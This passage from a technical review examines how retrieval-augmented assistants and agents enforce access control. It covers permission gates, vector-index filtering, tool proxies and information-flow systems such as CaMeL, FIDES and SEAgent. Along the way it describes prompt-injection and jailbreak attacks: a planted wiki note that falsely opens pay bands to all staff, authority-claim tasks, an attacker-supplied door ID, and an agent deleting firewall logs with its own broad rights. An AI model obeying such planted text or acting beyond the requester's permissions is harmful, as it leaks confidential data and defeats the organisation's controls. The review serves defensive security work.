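Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, give the model a much larger part in the decision. The system's prompt contains the user's permission labels, and every retrieved passage carries a label of its own. Before answering, the model must write down which permissions the question and passages require, which ones the user holds and whether they match. It then answers or refuses. If *X* is the prompt, *T* the written authorisation and *Y* the answer, the model works in two steps:

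$$\pi(Y, T \mid X) = \pi(T \mid X)\,\pi(Y \mid X, T)$$

In the formula, the model first produces *T* and then bases its answer on both *T* and the prompt. Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on examples in which the user had the right permissions, the wrong ones or none.

The training reduced accuracy when users had the right permissions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 86.1% of questions about Wikipedia passages correctly, compared with 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest drop was 10.3 percentage points, for Mistral 7B on questions from 57 academic subjects. When users had the wrong permissions or none, the models refused nearly every time.

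The researchers then asked the models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, using prompts written to get around the refusal. Some prompts cited an authority's endorsement. When the user held the wrong permission, the attacks succeeded in at most 0.27% of cases, and appeals to authority never did. When the user held no permission, attacks on the smallest model succeeded in up to 9.1% of cases. These are good results for small models, but a rate of 0.14%, or one question in 732, would give about a 75% chance of at least one release in 1,000 independent attempts.

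All of these attacks came through the user's prompt. Li and colleagues mention malicious text in documents as a reason for their work but didn't test it. In another experiment, they took requests that the model should have allowed and inserted a contradiction into the written authorisation, such as a false conclusion that the permissions didn't match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, so the answer depends heavily on what the model has just written. They don't report the reverse experiment, which would insert a false conclusion that the permissions do match and test whether the model releases something it should refuse. If text in a retrieved passage could produce that conclusion, the same dependence would help an attacker.

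It is also unclear what the model adds when the documents are retrieved. An administrator has already assigned the labels, and one line of ordinary code can check whether a user's labels include those a passage requires. The test counts an answer as a refusal if it contains the word "Sorry", so a system that silently removed the forbidden passages could score badly without leaking anything. The method is more useful when the knowledge is in the model's parameters, because there is no passage to remove and something has to work out which permission a question needs.

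### A model as the access system

*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) replaces the access rules with a model. Zisad and Hasan fine-tuned Mistral 7B to decide requests in a homework system with seven rules. For example, only the author may submit an assignment, and a teacher may grade it only after two reviews. The model allows or denies each request and gives a reason in plain English. It was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based control, 27.5% for control by each file's owner and 14.5% for role-based control.

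Those comparisons are misleading. A program generated the training and test data by applying the seven rules to invented requests, so ordinary code had already decided every case correctly. The conventional systems scored badly because the versions in the test couldn't handle conditions such as the number of reviews. On grading requests, all three got every decision wrong and the model got every one right. But attribute-based control can use a review count if an administrator supplies it as an attribute.

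LLMAC's explanations could still help an auditor, or a student who wants to know why the system refused a request, though code can also attach a reason to each of seven rules. A fluent explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the rule it cites. The model received requests in a fixed format and read no documents, so a hostile document could not reach it. Zisad and Hasan leave prompt injection to future work.

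### Records with mixed contents

Language models may be more useful for documents that contain several kinds of information. A clinic's insurance form, for example, can include both a diagnosis and a billing code. If the whole form has one access-control list, the clinic must either show the billing clerk both or hide both. A language model can read the form and propose how to divide it, which a program that only checks access lists can't do.

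There is little evidence for this. In the clinic experiment, the models' tier errors were concentrated in records that combined clinical and financial material. Individual models gave the right tier to 48% to 88% of the financial documents and 59% to 79% of the ordinary clinical ones. But each model had to choose one tier for the whole document, so the test doesn't show how well it could have separated the clinical parts from the financial ones. Jayaraman and colleagues assigned each record to a domain, and Li and colleagues used document titles as labels, so neither method had to divide a document.

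If a model proposed the divisions, a person would still have to decide who may read each part. Thornton and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a similar arrangement in which the model drafts the descriptive labels, an accountable person checks the access-control lists, and the gate enforces the result.

### Models that draft access rules

A model can also help earlier, by translating a written policy into code before anybody relies on it. A gate can then apply the finished rule without a model. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested this translation with Rego, a language that many organisations use to write access rules.

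They compared a single prompt with a pipeline that works in stages. The pipeline first checks that a sentence is an access rule and splits it into parts, such as who may do what to which resource and under what condition. It compares these parts with a list of terms that the organisation allows, and only then writes the code. Other programs compile the code, check its style and run tests on it, and the model gets up to three rounds to correct faults in the code. Both methods used the same Claude model on 372 written rules:

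| Measure | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Rules turned into code that passed every check | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| The same, among the 77 rules that both methods attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibitions that took effect | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| "Own records only" conditions kept | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conditions on status, such as "pending", kept | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the overall difference arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 rules, while the pipeline accepted 206. Code that looks correct but permits too much is more dangerous than missing code, because an administrator knows when code is missing. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe models that turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or dropped the words "for their team", in code that compiles without an error. The table has too few prohibitions and conditions to show how often the pipeline would make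 these mistakes in practice.

Passing every check also doesn't prove that the code matches the original rule. The pipeline derives both the code and the tests from the same list of parts. If the model misread "the assigned nurse" at the start, both could contain the same mistake, and the code would still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to generate the tests separately.

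An administrator can at least catch these errors before they do harm by reading a drafted rule, testing it on a few employees and correcting it. The gate then applies the corrected rule every time. But in design A, the model interprets the rule again for each question, and nobody reviews the interpretation.

A reviewer has to check who made a rule as well as what it says. The pipeline can search large batches of text for access rules, and it recognises a rule by its content. The wiki note at Ben's firm has a subject, an action and a resource, so the pipeline would probably accept it and produce code that correctly implements it, opening the pay bands to all staff. Amira would need to notice that nobody with authority had made the rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recommend human validation where security is critical, but they didn't measure how often a reviewer would catch a bad draft.

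## Tests of access checks placed outside the model

After Amira approves a rule about the pay bands, a program has to apply it to every question. In design B, that program is the gate. How well it works depends on where in the process it checks access, whose rights the assistant uses and how accurate the access-control lists are.

### From a login to a prompt

Suppose Ben asks the assistant for his pay band. A careful version of design B handles the question in five steps:

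1. The system establishes who Ben is from his login, which attaches a signed token with his name to the question. The gate never takes his identity from the question itself, so typing "I'm Amira" changes nothing.
2. The search covers the chunks that the index marks as open to Ben. It returns document numbers and similarity scores, but no text.
3. The gate looks up each document number in the current access-control list and decides whether Ben may read that document.
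4. The system requests the permitted documents from the shared drive in Ben's name, so the drive applies its own check too.
5. The system adds only the text that the drive has returned to the prompt, and logs which passages it used.

Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* gives a small working example. SpiceDB is an open-source permission system modelled on Google's Zanzibar, and Maheshwar works for AuthZed, the company that develops it. A user called Kim has permission to read two documents, one stating that staff get 50 paid holidays a year and one giving the quarterly revenue. The assistant answers Kim's question about holidays. After the program deletes Kim's permission for the holiday document, the assistant replies that the context doesn't mention holidays, because the sentence about them is no longer in the model's prompt.

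The example leaves out parts of the five steps. Kim's name is written into the code, whereas a working system would take it from the login. The database also stores the text alongside the vectors, so the code doesn't fetch it separately from the original source. The documentation for OpenFGA, another open-source permission system, describes similar checks for both application-owned and third-party documents.

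### The requester's rights and no others

The fourth step adds protection only if the assistant has no rights of its own on the shared drive. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* warns that in many deployments the agent's technical access differs from what the user is entitled to see. Okta, which sells identity software, recommends the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard. The assistant exchanges Ben's token for one that lets it act for him at a particular service.

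The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes what can happen when an agent acts with its own permissions instead of the requester's. In its example, an organisation gives an agent broad rights so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The deletion would have failed if the agent had held only that employee's rights. The guidance also warns against a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's.

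The program that splits documents into chunks and builds the index at Ben's firm does need to read all 1,000 documents. The firm can run it separately, under an account that the assistant can't use. The program takes no questions from staff, and it only splits and converts the text of Ben's wiki page, so it can't act on anything written there. Design C loses this advantage because a language model reads the documents at the same stage.

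### When a check gives no answer

Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, which programmers call "failing closed", denies access unless permission is confirmed. Maheshwar's code admits a document only if SpiceDB explicitly replies that Kim has permission. His function for summarising Kim's documents also stops if the list of permitted documents is empty. Treating an empty list as the absence of any restriction would open the whole collection to people who may read none of it.

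Failing closed makes the assistant less available, because Ben can't look up his parental leave if the permission service stops working. A partial failure is harder to spot. Suppose the check on the 2024 pay policy times out while the check on the 2022 policy succeeds. The model then receives only the 2022 policy, which contains a permission the firm has since withdrawn, and may give Ben a wrong answer. The assistant could warn him that some checks didn't finish, without naming the documents.

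### Filtering before, during or after the search

Maheshwar demonstrates filtering before and after the search. In the first version, the program gets a list of every document Kim may view and searches only those. In the second, it searches everything, then checks each result and discards those Kim may not view. Filtering after the search is easy to add to an existing system, but the number of results it removes depends on how much of the collection the requester may read.

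Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, generated four permission schemes for their tests, in which the average user could read between 3.6% and 28.5% of the documents. Suppose that each of the top *k* results is readable with probability *s*, independently of the others. The average number of readable results is then *ks*, and the chance that none is readable is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-s)^k$$

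For a top-10 search, this gives:

| Share of the collection the requester may read | Average readable results in the top 10 | Chance that none is readable | Candidates needed for 10 readable results on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.36 | 69% | 278 |
| 5.4% | 0.54 | 57% | 185 |
| 12.8% | 1.28 | 25% | 78 |
| 28.5% | 2.85 | 3% | 35 |

A system can retrieve more candidates to make up for the ones it discards, but the last column gives only averages. Someone allowed to read 3.6% of the collection would still get fewer than ten readable results from 278 candidates almost half the time, so the system would have to keep extending the search until it found enough.

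The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because documents on one subject often have the same restrictions. Ben is allowed to read 96% of his firm's documents, so the formula gives him 9.6 readable results out of ten. But if he asks about pay, most of the best matches could come from the 40 HR files. An engineer who asks about engineering would probably lose very few results to the filter.

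Filtering during the search is more complicated. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, which links each vector to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the question. A search limited to readable vectors might get stuck, because the route between two of them may pass through a forbidden one. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes two existing remedies. ACORN gives each vector a longer list of neighbours so that the readable ones stay connected, and Filtered-DiskANN adds links that take the labels into account.

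### Speed and recall

A firm could also give each role its own index of only the documents that role may read. Searches would then need no filter, but the firm would have to store a separate copy of each document for every role that can read it. Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million passages from Wikipedia, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. They ran 1,000 searches, each for the ten closest passages that the user could read. They compared speeds at a recall of 0.95, meaning that the searches returned 95% of the passages they should have found.

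Their system, HoneyBee, groups roles into overlapping partitions and copies documents between them up to a storage limit. The table compares it with a single shared index that the system filters after the search:

| Permission scheme | Storage with an index per role | Storage with an index per combination of roles | HoneyBee's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments, one role per user | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 times as fast, with 1.4 times the storage |
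| Random permissions | 3.8 times | 74.9 times | 1.3 times as fast, with 1.9 times the storage |
| Job functions grouped into roles, up to three roles per user | 7 times | 134 times | Over twice as fast, with about 3 times the storage |
| The same, with up to nine roles per user | 7 times | 408 times | Little room for improvement |

HoneyBee gained most under the departmental hierarchy, where each user could read only a small, well-defined part of the collection. In the last scheme, users could read 28.5% of the collection on average, and the shared index was nearly as fast as a separate index for each role.

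Han and colleagues explain this with a simple cost model. Let *N* be the number of vectors in an index, *N_r* the number that role *r* may read, and *e* the number of candidates that the search would keep if everything were readable. The estimated cost of a search is

$$C = a\log N + b\,\lambda e + c, \qquad \lambda = \left\lceil \frac{N}{N_r} \right\rceil$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants measured on the machine, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a role may read 3.6% of the vectors, λ is 28, so a search that would have kept 100 candidates has to keep 2,800. If it may read 96%, as Ben may, λ is only 2. Han and colleagues therefore recommend separate partitions for people with narrow access, and a shared index with a filter for people who may read most of the collection.

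They also built a faster system, VEDA, which first groups vectors that exactly the same roles may read, then copies or merges these groups within a storage limit. A search begins with the groups that the role may read in full, and searches mixed groups more deeply only if they might contain a closer match. On three datasets, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as another system called SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. A variant, EffVEDA, was nearly as fast and planned the groups for a million vectors in less than four seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

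Those figures come from VEDA's developers and from searches by users with one role each. Zhong and colleagues also used generated permissions and chose their questions at random, so neither set of results predicts the speed at a particular firm. A small firm may not need any of these systems. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every vector is faster than HNSW for small groups. With 1,000 documents, Ben's firm could probably compare his question with every chunk he is allowed to read, which would find the closest ones without searching any of the others.

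### The proxy experiment

The most direct comparison between a rule in the prompt and a check outside the model concerns tools instead of documents. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) assembled 507 tools for jobs such as issuing refunds, managing code and sending messages, and described them in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Uppala also wrote 200 tasks designed to draw an agent towards a tool outside its role. For example, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to refund $5,000.

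Each model worked under three conditions. In one it saw permitted and forbidden tools together, with no guidance. In another the prompt also listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy, which is a program between the agent and the tools, removed the forbidden ones before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
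|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models selected forbidden tools 48.5% to 68.5% of the time when the operator had given them no rule against it, so these rates don't show disobedience. According to the paper's abstract, models did this just as often even when instructed not to, but the rates in its results are 4.0% to 37.0% with that instruction. The list therefore reduced forbidden selections for all three models, though much less for Qwen than for the others.

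Claims of rank worked particularly well on Haiku, which selected a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. Qwen did worse on requests that implied a forbidden action without naming it. It failed 58% of these with the list and 52% without, a difference of only three tasks out of 50.

Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline. In another test, he allowed them to make no call and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With the list in the prompt, Haiku made no call for 99% of them, so it selected a forbidden tool at most once. The requests differed from those in the main test, but the result suggests that 11.5% overstates how often Haiku would break the rule if it could refuse. Llama made no call for only 13% of the requests and Qwen for 35%. Uppala doesn't report how many of their calls went to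 forbidden tools.

The proxy's 0% follows from how it is built. A model can't select a tool that isn't on its list, and a second check blocks any forbidden tool it names anyway, perhaps because it made up the name or read it in planted text. As long as the code works, the rate would be zero for any model and any wording. The 600 trials with the proxy therefore test the code rather than the models, as do the error-free decisions that Privacy Conductor's gate made with human labels.

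The 0% result also doesn't cover everything that could go wrong. Uppala assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' identities or tampered with the register of tools, and he excludes agents that pass work to other agents with wider rights. A tool with the wrong label would also get through. The experiment counted only how often agents selected forbidden tools, so it would have missed an agent that used a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, such as emailing a report to an attacker.

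The proxy added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds on one machine, while a language model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. Uppala estimates that listing 500 tools in the prompt would use about 25,000 tokens per request. Across 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded more often with the proxy than with the list (82.1% versus 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% versus 60.7%). The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so Qwen's lower score must have come from how it behaved when it saw fewer tools.

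### Permissions that reach the index late

Permissions stored in the index are quick to look up but can be out of date. Suppose Amira removes Clara's access to the pay-band table at 9.05 and the index next updates its permissions at 10.00. A filter that relies on the index would still give Clara the table for 55 minutes. With hourly updates, a withdrawn permission would remain in force for half an hour on average.

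Practical advice on this point conflicts. kshirol-dev's *Securing RAG Pipelines*, an online course, warns about the lag and reports that Amazon's cloud division recommends checking permissions at the original source. An article on DZone, a website for programmers, instead tells developers to store permissions with each chunk and never look them up in a separate system at query time, because the lookup is slow and the two systems can become inconsistent. It advises reindexing the affected chunks if the rules change.

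The DZone method works only if every change triggers reindexing that finishes quickly. Storing the names of groups instead of people reduces the work, since Ben's move to HR would then change his own record instead of the records of 40 files. The speed argument is also weaker when only the last few candidates need checking, rather than the whole collection. Zanzibar completes most permission checks within 10 milliseconds, and a top-10 search needs at most ten checks.

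The five-step version of design B uses both methods. The copy in the index narrows the search, and the gate checks the current list before any text reaches the prompt, so withdrawing a permission takes effect at once. Granting one may still take effect late, because the search can leave out a newly opened document before it reaches the gate. Ben then goes without an answer for a while, but the delay doesn't release any restricted text.

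Late updates also affect agents that reuse earlier decisions. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a customer support agent relies on permissions stored when it started. An attacker who has taken over one of its components can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request. Stale text is a problem in commercial products too. In tests by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Copilot kept quoting deleted files for up to about three minutes.

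### Information that gets around the check

An access check can withhold a document's text from a user but still let them learn something about it. *Permit* (2026), which proposes controls inside the model, argues that information can still leak indirectly after documents are filtered, through search errors, wrong labels and the model's ability to infer what is missing. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also treats what a person can infer from retrieved knowledge as part of access control.

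Search results may reveal information about restricted files. Suppose the assistant normally lists ten sources, but shows Ben only two when he asks about redundancies in sales. If he knows that it filters results after the search, he can guess that eight documents on the subject are closed to him. Restricted files can also affect the order of the results he is allowed to see. BM25, the word-matching method that Thornton combined with vector search, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If the system counts words across all 1,000 documents, the HR files influence the scores of the other 960.

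Response times could also be a clue, because a shared index takes longer to search when more of the nearby vectors are off limits to the requester. Nobody seems to have measured how much a requester could learn from these leaks in a RAG system. An index that contains only what Ben may read, with its own word counts, would avoid all three leaks. The survey lists defences that make it harder to tell whether a particular document is in the collection, and notes that they commonly make a system less useful, slower or worse at finding documents.

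The vectors need protection too. OWASP warns that attackers can recover a significant amount of the original text from them, so anyone who can read the vector database directly may be able to bypass the access check.

Summaries raise a different problem because they are new documents with no access-control list of their own. Maheshwar's program can combine Kim's two documents into one sentence that gives both the holiday allowance and the revenue. If Kim saves that sentence in a folder open to all staff, the gate will release the revenue figure to everyone who asks. An assistant could cause the same kind of leak on its own, for instance by storing its answer to Amira's question about pay and reusing it when Ben asks the same question.

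A safe rule is to let someone read a summary only if they may read every source that went into it. For a summary of documents 1 to *n*, this means

$$\mathrm{readers}(\text{summary}) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{readers}(\text{document}_i)$$

where the symbol on the right stands for the people who appear on all the lists. If Amira asks for a summary of the staff handbook and the pay-band table, only HR may read the result, even if the summary barely mentions pay. The rule can be too strict, since a summary of ten documents from different departments might have no permitted readers except the person who requested it. Somebody with authority over the sources would then have to decide whether to share it more widely.

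Linked records can cause a similar leak. Some RAG systems follow links between records, so a search might start from a customer file that Ben is allowed to read and end at a contract that he isn't. The survey describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which rechecks authorisation at every step.

### Lists that permit too much

A gate enforces an access-control list even if the list contains a mistake. The text of Maheshwar's tutorial says that the program will remove Kim's access to document 456, the revenue figures, but the code removes access to document 123, the holiday allowance. SpiceDB applied the change as coded, so Kim kept access to the revenue figures. A reader can spot this in the output of a two-document example, but an administrator with thousands of files might not.

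Companies often give people wider access than intended, which security staff call oversharing. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, opens with a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot tells her that she will lose her job in February, because it has found the restructuring plan. Copilot can use only files that the employee can already open, but people may have that access through a site shared with the whole company, a public link or a group that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

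Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He gave no figures, and Zenity sells products that monitor agents. But his explanation is plausible. Employees could always have found these files, but most gave up after a few dead ends, which protected files that the permissions did not. An assistant searches every file it can access for every question.

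Oversharing has the same result as a release against policy, but the recorded policy permits it. Ben gets the pay-band table because the access-control list grants access to "all staff", although nobody in HR intended that. Neither a better model nor a stricter gate can fix this, because the intended rule isn't written down anywhere the program can read it. The firm has to review its permissions, and Microsoft publishes a plan for doing so. The firm could also log in as an ordinary employee, ask the assistant about pay and redundancies, and check which documents the search returns.

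A safeguard's code can also be wrong. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged an error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent this. The emails were in the users' own drafts and sent items, so they did not reach new readers. Microsoft said it had dealt with the error.

### What official guidance recommends

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends a vector database that takes permissions into account, with strict separation between groups of users. In its example, several groups share one database and a search by one group returns another group's data. The entry also recommends labelling documents when a firm combines sources, and keeping an unalterable log of retrievals.

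OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the whole list in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first and that vector and embedding weaknesses fell one place to ninth. The security company Invicti says the scope of the vector entry hasn't changed. The ranking comes mainly from a vote, checked against thousands of reported incidents, so the lower position doesn't mean that a firm with confidential files can worry less about these weaknesses.

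In a post on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix this one. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He is sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text. He is also sceptical of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

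In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance, which the UK Centre co-wrote, goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent access to HR files would be hard to reconcile with that guidance, even with a good access check outside the model.

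David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. If Amira's assistant read a message from Ben, it could use only what Ben may see, so the pay-band table would stay out of its reply. Applied strictly, the rule would also limit Amira to Ben's rights whenever her search returned a page he had written. If the prompt contained pages by five colleagues, she would have only the rights that all five share.

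## Tests of limits on what a readable document can influence

Ben's wiki note passes every access check in design B, because all staff may read the wiki. When Amira's search returns the note, it appears in the prompt beside files that only HR may open. Limiting Amira to Ben's rights would protect those files but leave her with an assistant that can do very little.

The firm could instead give the assistant only the rights that each task needs. In 2,000 simulated cases, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker left a hijacked agent with an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions. But if the task is to email a file, the agent must still be able to send email, and the broker doesn't record whose text influenced the email.

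### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching labels to data and carrying them along whenever a program copies, combines or passes on the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds. Secrecy labels mark data as public or secret and limit where it may go, while integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted and limit what it may influence.

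Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, also describe a finer version in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, in which the labels are sets of people. Let *R*(*x*) be the people who may read *x* and *W*(*x*) the people who could have written part of it. For text that draws on both *x* and *y*,

$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

The first half is the safe rule for summaries, which requires a reader to have access to every source. The second half means that anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result.

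In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba worked out the matching rule for integrity, that low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity decisions. In the strict form, a trusted program may not read less trusted data. In a milder form it may, but its trust level then drops to that of the data, and it can no longer change anything more trusted. An assistant that searches a wiki has to follow the milder form.

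### An email about pay

Suppose Amira asks the assistant to email the pay-band table to Clara, along with the date of the next pay review, which is on the wiki. Ben has added a line to that wiki page stating that he receives a copy of the table too. The labels are then as follows:

| Text | Who may read it | Who could have written part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-band table | Amira and Clara | Amira and Clara |
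| Wiki page | All 40 staff | All 40 staff |
| The model's context after reading both | Amira and Clara | All 40 staff |

Costa and colleagues' secrecy policy permits a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it, so it blocks the copy to Ben and allows the one to Clara. Their integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. If the firm counts the wiki as untrusted, this policy blocks both emails.

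The secrecy policy alone would keep the table from Ben, but he could still get the assistant to delete a file or send Clara something misleading. The integrity policy alone would let Amira send the table to somebody outside HR on purpose, because the decision would be hers. Firms often want to allow this, since people with authority do make exceptions.

The integrity policy also blocked the email Amira had asked for. Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping the wiki text away from the model that chooses the actions.

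### A plan written before the documents arrive

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Amira, the program would fetch the table and the wiki page, get the date from the page, and send the table and the date to Clara. A second model, which has no tools, reads the wiki page and returns the date. Ordinary code runs the program and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, this code checks the tags against the policy.

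Ben's line reaches only the second model. It might make that model return the wrong date, but it can't add a recipient, because the program already names Clara.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest and its security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences.

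A fixed plan can still use a false value. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* with a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so CaMeL carried out the steps the owner wanted but gave the attacker access. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have blocked both the attack and the genuine request.

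CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it. If a firm requires HR's approval before any pay file is sent outside the firm, a long task without that approval might run almost to the end before failing. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it starts, by translating it into a finite set of states and searching every path for a violation. Their method overestimates what a loop might do, so it can reject a safe plan.

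### Hidden text and one-word answers

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. The system hides a result from the model only if reading it would make the model's context less trusted. When a result is hidden, the model gets a variable name in place of the text. It can pass the variable to a tool unread, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents.

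Some tasks require the planning model to get information from the hidden text. If Amira wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her inbox, the planner has to find out whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A firm may then let the planner act on that answer, because one word is very unlikely to carry an instruction.

An attacker who makes an authority claim, however, may need only a one-word answer from the model. Suppose Amira asks the assistant to send Ben the pay-band table if the firm has opened the pay bands to all staff. The second model reads Ben's note and answers yes. If the firm's policy treats that answer as trusted, the release counts as Amira's own decision and the assistant sends the table. This is an inference from the design, since Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers in their experiments.

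They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced the number to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, so the checks alone were enough to stop the attacks. Hiding the text mattered because it let the agent finish more of its work. The table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 when nobody was attacking:

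| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did 16 percentage points better on average than the ordinary agent with checks. But if a firm that has no checks today adopted FIDES, its average would fall from 84% to 61%, or to 50% with GPT-4o. Current models may lose less, because o1 and GPT-4o are both old and o1 handled the hidden variables better than GPT-4o did.

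The result of zero attacks also depends on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real firm doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

Their formal guarantee covers data that the assistant sends directly, but not what an observer can work out from its behaviour. If the assistant invites only underpaid staff to a meeting, the guest list reveals who is underpaid. Replies to the user also count as harmless by default. EchoLeak sent data out through a link in the assistant's reply, so a firm would have to apply the checks to replies too.

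### One label for a whole knowledge base

In SEAgent, published in January 2026, Ji and colleagues apply mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs every agent and tool. During a task, a program graphs which tools, agents and knowledge bases have passed information to one another. Each knowledge base has one integrity label, either "trusted" or "unfiltered". Once text from an unfiltered knowledge base reaches the agent, SEAgent blocks all but low-sensitivity tools.

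The researchers tested this with harmful instructions planted in retrieved text. An unprotected agent carried them out in 50% of cases involving financial harm, 58% involving data security and 80% involving physical harm. With SEAgent, no attack succeeded. As with Uppala's proxy, this result follows from the design, because the rule forbids the sequence of events that the attacks needed.

SEAgent seems to add little delay and raise few false alarms. In one test, its policy checks took less than 6 milliseconds on average. In a separate test with 214 harmless tasks, it raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, and two (5%) when a task needed three or more. Both occurred after the agent had read Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also remove the protection against malicious edits.

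Those harmless tasks used tools rather than knowledge bases, so they don't show how often the rule for knowledge bases would block harmless work. At Ben's firm it might do so constantly, because the shared drive includes a wiki that everyone can edit. A single label for the drive would have to be "unfiltered", and the assistant couldn't send an email after searching it. To avoid this, the firm would need to split the drive into several knowledge bases.

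SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. An attack that nobody wrote a rule for would go through. But its memory avoids the problem that Fei and colleagues found with summaries. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each round. When a later question depends on an earlier result, it brings back the stored original with the record of where it came from.

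### Claims without the surrounding text

CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent mainly protect actions. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) apply information-flow control to the answer. In their system, *Cordon-MAS*, the model that writes the answer never receives a retrieved document.

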